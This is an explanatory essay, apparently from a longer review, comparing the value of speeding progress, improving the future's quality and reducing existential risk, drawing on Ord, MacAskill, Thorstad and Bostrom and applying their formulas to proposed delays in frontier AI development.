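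Both of them would want to prevent the lock-in, so this is partly a dispute about labels. But it is easy to imagine a smaller lock-in, such as one in which a set of values permanently reduces the value of humanity's future by 30 percent. That is well short of the nine-tenths loss that Ord's cutoff requires, so preventing it is a true enhancement, and nobody could make the improvement later. In the example, lowering the probability of such a lock-in by one percentage point would be worth about 29,865. Ord's reply therefore reclassifies the worst cases, but preventing many other lock-ins could still count as an enhancement.

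### Surviving and flourishing

In the *Better Futures* series, MacAskill treats the expected value of the future as the product of Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future, which he defines as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

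In his illustration, humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving, and flourishing, the expected value of the future if humanity survives, is 10 percent of the value of the best feasible future. The expected value of the future is therefore 8 percent of the best feasible. Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 10 percent, an increase of 2 points. Perfecting the futures in which humanity survives would raise it to 80 percent, an increase of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising flourishing from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as guaranteeing survival.

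Ord's factors give the same result. Survival can improve by a factor of at most 1.25, from 80 to 100 percent, while value can improve by a factor of at most 10. Subtracting 1 from each factor leaves 0.25 and 9, and 9 is 36 times 0.25.

The ratio depends heavily on the two estimates. It is 361 if the estimates are 95 percent for surviving and 5 percent for flourishing, but only about 1.9 if they are 65 and 50 percent. In a discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill noted that if the estimate for flourishing is 10 percent or less, flourishing is the larger problem whenever existential risk this century is below 90 percent.

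The ratio also depends on what counts as surviving. MacAskill (2026), in *Supplement*, treats a future as lost only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, a much stricter cutoff than Ord's. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving in this sense. In nine out of ten of those futures, bad values become permanent and leave 1 percent of the best feasible value, while the rest reach 91 percent. Flourishing then averages 10 percent, which makes it 36 times as large a problem as survival. If the cutoff is instead a tenth of the best feasible value, the 1 percent futures count as existential catastrophes. Surviving is then 8 percent and flourishing 91 percent, so existential risk is more than 100 times as large a problem as flourishing. Because both calculations use the same futures and probabilities, the factor of 36 doesn't refute Ord's ranking, but it does suggest that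 there may be more to gain from preventing bad lock-ins than from preventing extinction.

The supplement also argues that preventing a catastrophe may save a worse future than average, because badly run worlds may face more risk. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with flourishing at 19 percent and a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with flourishing at 1 percent and a 38 percent risk. If people prevent a catastrophe, there is a 95 percent chance that they live in the badly run world. The future they save then has an expected flourishing of 1.9 percent, about a fifth of the overall average of 10 percent, so saving it is worth about a fifth as much as the average suggests. Ord's formula leaves out this effect because it uses the same v̄ whichever risk people prevent. MacAskill acknowledges that the correlation could also run the other way.

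How much anyone can do about a problem depends on more than its size. The supplement suggests that flourishing is around 100 times as large a problem as survival and 10 to 100 times as neglected, but also 10 to 100 times less tractable. The last two roughly cancel, so the figures, taken literally, would still favor flourishing by a factor of 100. But the tractability estimate is the least certain of the three, and MacAskill claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable.

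He gives several reasons to expect slow progress on flourishing. One country or company can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rules for settling space or for the rights of AI systems would often require international agreement. People may also oppose changes that go against their interests. But preventing AI takeover looked just as intractable a decade ago, before researchers and new organizations made it a field people could work in.

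MacAskill's low estimate of flourishing has also drawn objections. In an essay with Fin Moorhouse, he models a future's value as the product of many factors between 0 and 1, so several moderate failures can waste most of the possible value. Ten factors of 0.8, for instance, multiply to about 0.11. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that hundreds of factors could make the average future 10²⁰ times less valuable than a near-best one. Work on flourishing would then probably matter more than work on survival, even if flourishing were extremely hard to make progress on. The same critique calls the model a major mistake because its factors can't be negative, although people could easily create futures worse than nothing.

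In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a participant argued that future humans will be so different from us that we should expect the future to be neutral on average. Moorhouse answered that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they thought such futures very unlikely or not worth considering. In Ord's formulas, enhancements and better odds of survival are worth nothing if v̄ is zero and do harm if it is negative, but a gain is still worth δv·τ in either case.

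### *Beyond Existential Risk*

Bostrom proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb that people who want to do the most good impartially should maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi argue that following it can make the future worse. In their example, small terrorist groups could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce this century's extinction risk from 1 percent to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce the value of civilization by 5 percent at all later times.

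The expected value of the future is 0.99V without the government and 0.95V with it. Following Maxipok would still mean choosing the government, which in the example trajectory would lower the expected value by about 398,200. The government would be worth having only if it removed more than 5 percentage points of risk.

Maxipok would be a better guide if almost all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, because people could then do little except move probability from the first group to the second. MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons to expect this:

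- Societies that survive might converge on the best way to live. They reply that a permanent dictator could learn what is good and not care.
- There might be a low upper limit on how good a future can be, so that most surviving societies would come close to it. They reply that there is probably no matching limit on how bad a future can be, which leaves a wide range of outcomes below zero.
- The best uses of resources might be thousands of times better than typical ones, so that any society that missed them would achieve almost nothing. They are agnostic about this, but note that different groups could control different shares of space. The total value would then depend on how much went to those who used it best.

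One reader thought the last point could support the opposite conclusion. If a vast number of groups divide space, their differences average out, and the total becomes hard for anyone to change except by preventing extinction before the division. MacAskill and Assadi's argument works better if there are only a few groups.

Another reader objected that Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, so a case where it fails doesn't show that people should stop using it. This reader found a weaker claim more plausible: most lock-ins that lead away from the best futures leave less than 10 percent of those futures' value, so they are existential catastrophes themselves. Ord's reply to MacAskill relied on much the same idea. Neither side has good evidence about how much value a typical lock-in would destroy.

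MacAskill and Assadi think a lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. One possible cause is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas. People could assign an AGI to enforce a constitution. Unlike human officials, it could copy itself exactly, store backups and check its goals against earlier versions. Space settlement is another possible cause. If the distances between stars make settled star systems easy to defend, whoever arrives first could keep them indefinitely. Earlier events could affect both outcomes. For example, a dictator who secured only ten years in power might use that time to extend their rule until AGI arrived. A skeptical reader doubted that even an AGI's values would stay fixed, because new evidence could change its aims or the meaning of the concepts it uses to describe them.

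MacAskill and Assadi would replace Maxipok with a focus on "grand challenges", events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent. One practical objection is that rival governments can agree not to end the world even if they want different futures, but choosing which values to lock in would divide them. Some of MacAskill and Assadi's proposals avoid this problem because they would delay a lock-in without requiring anyone to agree on values first. Examples are a temporary ban on claiming resources in space and a clause that makes a major treaty expire unless countries renew it.

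## Comparing progress with existential risk reduction, and what follows for AI

Ord distinguishes changes whose value grows only with how good the future is from those whose value grows only with how long it lasts. He does this to see which changes matter most if the future is very long or very good.

| Change | Value | Grows with height | Grows with duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement, exogenous end | (v_τ − v₀)δt | yes | no |
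| Advancement, endogenous end | −v₀δt | no | no |
| Speed-up, exogenous end | (v_τ − v̄)(1 − 1/γt)τ | yes | yes, except on a plateau |
| Speed-up, endogenous end | −v̄(1 − 1/γt)τ | yes, as a loss | yes, as a loss |
| Gain | δv·τ | no | yes |
| Enhancement | (γv − 1)v̄τ | yes | yes |
| Better odds of survival | (γp − 1)v̄τ | yes | yes |

The longer humanity lasts, the less advancements are worth relative to gains, enhancements and better odds of survival. Gains are worth less relative to the others the better life becomes. If life never gets much better than it is today, gains keep their value but advancements are worth almost nothing.

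### Break-even conditions

An advancement with an exogenous end beats a gain when (v_τ − v₀)δt is greater than δv·τ. Dividing both sides by (v_τ − v₀)τ gives:

δt/τ > δv/(v_τ − v₀)

The left side is the advancement as a share of humanity's remaining time. The right side is the gain as a share of the rise from the present height to the final one. Because both are fractions, we can compare a number of years with an amount of value. In the example trajectory, which climbs from 1 to 10 and lasts a million years, a one-year advancement matches a gain of 9 millionths of a unit.

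An enhancement beats a gain when γv − 1 > δv/v̄. The duration τ doesn't appear in this condition because the value of both changes grows in proportion to it.

An advancement beats an improvement in survival when (v_τ − v₀)δt is greater than (γp − 1)v̄τ, or:

(δt/τ) × (v_τ − v₀)/v̄ > γp − 1

In the example, the left side for one year is a millionth times 9/9.955, or about 9 parts in 10 million. If humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving near-term risks, a one-year advancement is worth as much as raising that chance to 80.00007 percent. With a plateau of a billion years, the equivalent increase would be about a thousand times smaller.

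Ord thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve than an overall advancement, which requires progress in every field by a great many people. Existential risk is neglected, so a small group can make a larger difference, and he guesses that people working on it have already reduced the risk by 0.0001 percent. He has no measurement of either effect, so the ranking depends partly on his judgment of what small groups can do.

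MacAskill pointed out that some actions could shift progress by far more than a year. A collapse to pre-industrial technology might set humanity back thousands of years, and a long stagnation might delay progress by hundreds or thousands. Ord agreed and said he had been thinking of a normal economic trajectory. In the example, a 1,000-year delay at the present level would reduce value by 9,000 units, as much as a 0.09 percent relative reduction in the chance of survival. Preventing a likely delay of that length could be as valuable as some work on existential risk.

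The comparison also covers only pure advancements. Ord notes that differential progress can also affect existential risk or humanity's lasting values, and these effects could outweigh the advancement itself because they can grow with τ.

### Exponential growth

On a trajectory with a long plateau, (v_τ − v₀)/v̄ is close to 1. Advancements would be better than existential risk reduction only if the final height were far above the average, as it would be if value grew exponentially until the end. Suppose value grows by a fraction g each year. A one-year advancement then makes every later year better by the same fraction, so it acts as an enhancement. The break-even condition becomes roughly gδt > γp − 1, which doesn't depend on τ. At 2 percent growth, a one-year advancement would be as good as a 2 percent relative increase in the chance of survival, more than 20,000 times the figure in the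 example. This result still requires the end time to be exogenous.

Ord doubts that value will grow like this for very long. Economies have grown exponentially for a few centuries, but it is unclear whether value has. It probably has if value is proportional to population, but most theories of population ethics don't imply that. Physical limits also make endless exponential growth unlikely. David Thorstad, an editor of the volume, notes in *High risk, low reward* that if income per person kept growing by 2.1 percent a year from $12,000, it would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries, while the example trajectory lasts 10,000 centuries.

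MacAskill agreed that such growth is very unlikely, but its probability is above zero. The total value would be so enormous that even a tiny chance of it could account for most of the expected value of the future, and advancements would then rival risk reduction. He said he hated this argument, which he considers a case of fanaticism, or letting extremely small probabilities of extremely large value determine what to do.

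Ord replied that the small probability still counts against advancements. This answer is incomplete because reducing existential risk would get most of its value from the same unlikely worlds, so the small probability would count equally against it. After a million years of 2 percent growth, the height of the curve would be a number with more than 8,000 digits, and multiplying it by one in a trillion would remove only about 12 of them. Ord is unwilling to focus on such outcomes but admits he has no principled reason for setting them aside.

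### Delays to space settlement

If settlers spread in all directions at a constant speed, the volume they reach grows with the cube of time, and value might grow the same way. The final height of a cubic curve is four times its average, so a one-year advancement in a million-year future would be worth about as much as an improvement in survival of 4 parts in a million, which is still very small.

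Ord has also estimated how much value a delay would lose if what matters is how many stars humanity ever reaches. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, and in his model settlers who left now could get no farther than about 16.7 billion light years. Leaving a year later shortens this radius, R, by about one light year. Since volume is proportional to R³, the fraction of the reachable volume lost is about 3/R, which Ord puts at roughly 1 part in 5 billion. Leaving a year earlier would be worth as much as reducing existential risk by 1 in 5 billion, and he thinks gaining the year sounds a lot harder.

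MacAskill thought this estimate of the loss was too low if other civilizations are also expanding. On the "grabby aliens" model, civilizations spread quickly and keep what they reach first. He calculated that if humanity met some of them in about a billion years, it would lose a millionth of the resources it could otherwise have reached for each year of delay.

Ord's rough calculation gave a smaller correction. If civilizations arise D light years apart on average and expand at a fraction f of the speed of light, a year's delay loses about 3f/D of the reachable resources. With D at a billion and f close to 1, this is about 1 part in 300 million, or some 17 times the loss without aliens. The loss would reach a millionth only if civilizations were about 3 million light years apart. A thousand-year delay would lose 0.1 percent of reachable resources on MacAskill's figure but about 0.0003 percent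 on Ord's. Ord also thinks that humanity is more likely to be alone in the region it can affect. If it isn't, and the aliens use those resources well, the total loss is smaller than humanity's loss.

### If the danger never passes

The comparison with survival assumes that, once humanity gets through the present danger, it will probably have its whole future. Thorstad (2022) challenged this assumption in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, using a simple model that he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In the model, every century is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction. Adding up the value of all the centuries, each weighted by the chance that humanity survives through it, gives an expected future worth v(1 − r)/r. This is only four times the value of one century if the risk is 20 percent, but nearly 1,000 times if it is 0.1 percent.

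If people removed this century's risk, r, entirely, the chance of getting through the century would rise by r. Getting through is worth the value of the century itself, v, plus the expected value of the future after it, v(1 − r)/r, which adds up to v/r. Removing the risk is therefore worth r × v/r = v, or one century of value. This is true whatever the risk is, because when the risk is higher, there is more risk to remove but the expected future saved is shorter in the same proportion. Reducing the risk by a tenth is worth only 0.1v.

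The example trajectory avoids this result only because it assumes a million years after the danger. For humanity to expect a future that long, the risk must be about 0.01 percent per century. If the risk were 20 percent per century and didn't depend on progress, humanity could expect to last only a few centuries, all on the early part of the climb. A one-year advancement would then be worth as much as raising the chance of surviving an immediate threat by about 6 parts in 10,000, roughly 700 times the earlier figure. Constant high risk therefore reduces both the absolute value of existential risk reduction and its advantage over progress.

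When risk is high, growth in value makes reducing that risk only modestly more valuable. If the value of a century rises in proportion to the number of centuries from now, reducing this century's 20 percent risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v. If it rises with the square of that number, the reduction is worth 4.5v. If value stays constant, even reducing the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of v.

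Reducing risk this century is very valuable only if later risk falls. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase used by the astronomer Carl Sagan. If the 20 percent risk lasts for two centuries and then drops to 0.01 percent, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160v. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same reduction is worth 3v. At 50 centuries it is worth about 0.1v again, because humanity would almost certainly die out before the risk dropped.

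Thorstad doubts that risk will fall this far. People who think risk is high usually blame powerful new technologies, and future technologies will probably be more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how this would happen or why it would reduce risk so much. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risk. An engineered pathogen or a hostile AI could probably reach nearby planets too, and settling distant stars would take millennia.

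Thorstad considers the economic argument one of the best, but he objects that Aschenbrenner's 2020 model treats consumption as the source of risk, when the main threats come from technology. The later paper by Trammell and Aschenbrenner makes risk depend on technology, which addresses part of this objection, but its model still relies on a planner who responds optimally. Thorstad points out that countries tend to underfund safety because most of the benefit goes to others.

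One reply is that even a small chance that the hypothesis is true can greatly raise the value of reducing risk. Suppose there is only a 1 percent chance that risk drops to 0.01 percent after two centuries, and otherwise it stays at 20 percent forever. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 1.7v in expectation, 17 times its value under constant risk. In 2022 Thorstad called the hypothesis "probably false", which is consistent with a probability well above 1 percent.

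He also explicitly leaves out the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period. Bostrom (2026) suggests in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons if it shared human aims. The danger of creating it would also be mostly a transition risk, which humanity faces once rather than every century. Risk could plausibly fall this way, but only if the AI is safe and whoever controls it uses that power well.

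### Advancing and delaying AI

Ord's chapter hardly discusses AI. The application to AI comes from a discussion after its release, in which a reader, Michael St Jules, asked whether people could meaningfully advance progress other than through AI. Sufficiently advanced AI might reach later milestones so quickly that most earlier efforts to advance progress would be pointless. But hurrying its arrival would be extremely risky and could bring forward the end of humanity.

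Ord agreed that advancing AI might advance roughly everything, which would make it easier to advance progress through AI and harder to do so in any other way. He still thought it would be easier to reduce existential risk by 0.0001 percent than to advance AI by a year, especially without adding enough risk to outweigh the benefit. In the example, getting everything a year earlier is worth 9 units at best, and a drop in the chance of survival from 80 to 79.9999 percent would more than cancel that.

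A delay is a negative advancement, so the same formula gives the value lost by slowing down. Anthropic, a leading AI company, has delayed pretraining, the first major stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), saying the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and security. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

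If everything were delayed by three days and the end date stayed fixed, the loss in the example would be 9 × 3/365, or about 0.07 units, which is about 7 billionths of V. If the end also came three days later, the delay would slightly increase total value.

Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much such rules would delay superintelligence. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The table applies these estimates to the example and adds the upper end of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain.

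| Measure | Delay | Cost in units | Parts per billion of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | 3 days | 0.07 | 7 |
| 14-day waiting period | 37 days | 0.9 | 92 |
| 60-day waiting period | 126 days | 3.1 | 312 |
| Two extra years | 2 years | 18 | 1,808 |

Even the two-year delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of survival by 2 parts in a million. But a delay that held back safety research as much as capabilities would not make AI any safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues for slowing the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. This is differential progress, and its value depends on what researchers do with the extra time. It also depends on competitors, because the leading American companies are, by Amodei's account, rarely more than a few months apart.

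Delaying AI probably does less harm through lost progress than through continued exposure to other dangers. Suppose those dangers carry an existential risk of 0.1 percent a year, and safe AI would remove it. A three-day delay would add about 8 in a million to existential risk, a loss over 1,000 times as large as the lost progress. Waiting another year would make sense only if it lowered the risk from AI by at least about 0.1 percentage points.

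Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, whereas Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. In the example, the progress lost in a ten-year delay would be worth 90 units, or 9 parts in a million of V. That loss is too small to be a strong reason to reject a long slowdown. Amodei's worry that authoritarian states would build AI first is a more serious objection.

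### Counting only people alive now

Delay looks much worse to someone who counts only the interests of people now alive, as Bostrom does in his paper on timing. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because medicine would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 percent.

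On Ord's measure, the same benefit justifies far less risk. If everyone alive gained 1,360 years at the present quality of life, this would add about 1,360 units in the example, or 0.014 percent of V. If later generations gained nothing, the benefit would justify a risk of extinction only if that risk were below about 0.014 percent.

In Bostrom's models, it is often best to delay launching AI if waiting makes it safer, though usually by less than ten years. The best delay is shorter when safety progress is very fast, because AI soon becomes safe enough, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the actual system to study. Under many assumptions, he therefore favors moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

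The main harm from waiting in these models is that people keep dying, about 170,000 a day. Three days of delay would mean about half a million deaths, if superintelligence could have prevented them all. By Ord's measure, a pause could reasonably last much longer, as long as it kept reducing existential risk by more than other dangers added to it.

When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he wrote that he had also planned to analyze what timing would minimize existential risk, but had left that for future work. His 2003 paper had already shown that, from an impersonal standpoint, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. He also warns that a badly designed pause could increase the danger, for example by pushing development into secret military programs or by letting computing power build up until AI advances suddenly when the pause ends.
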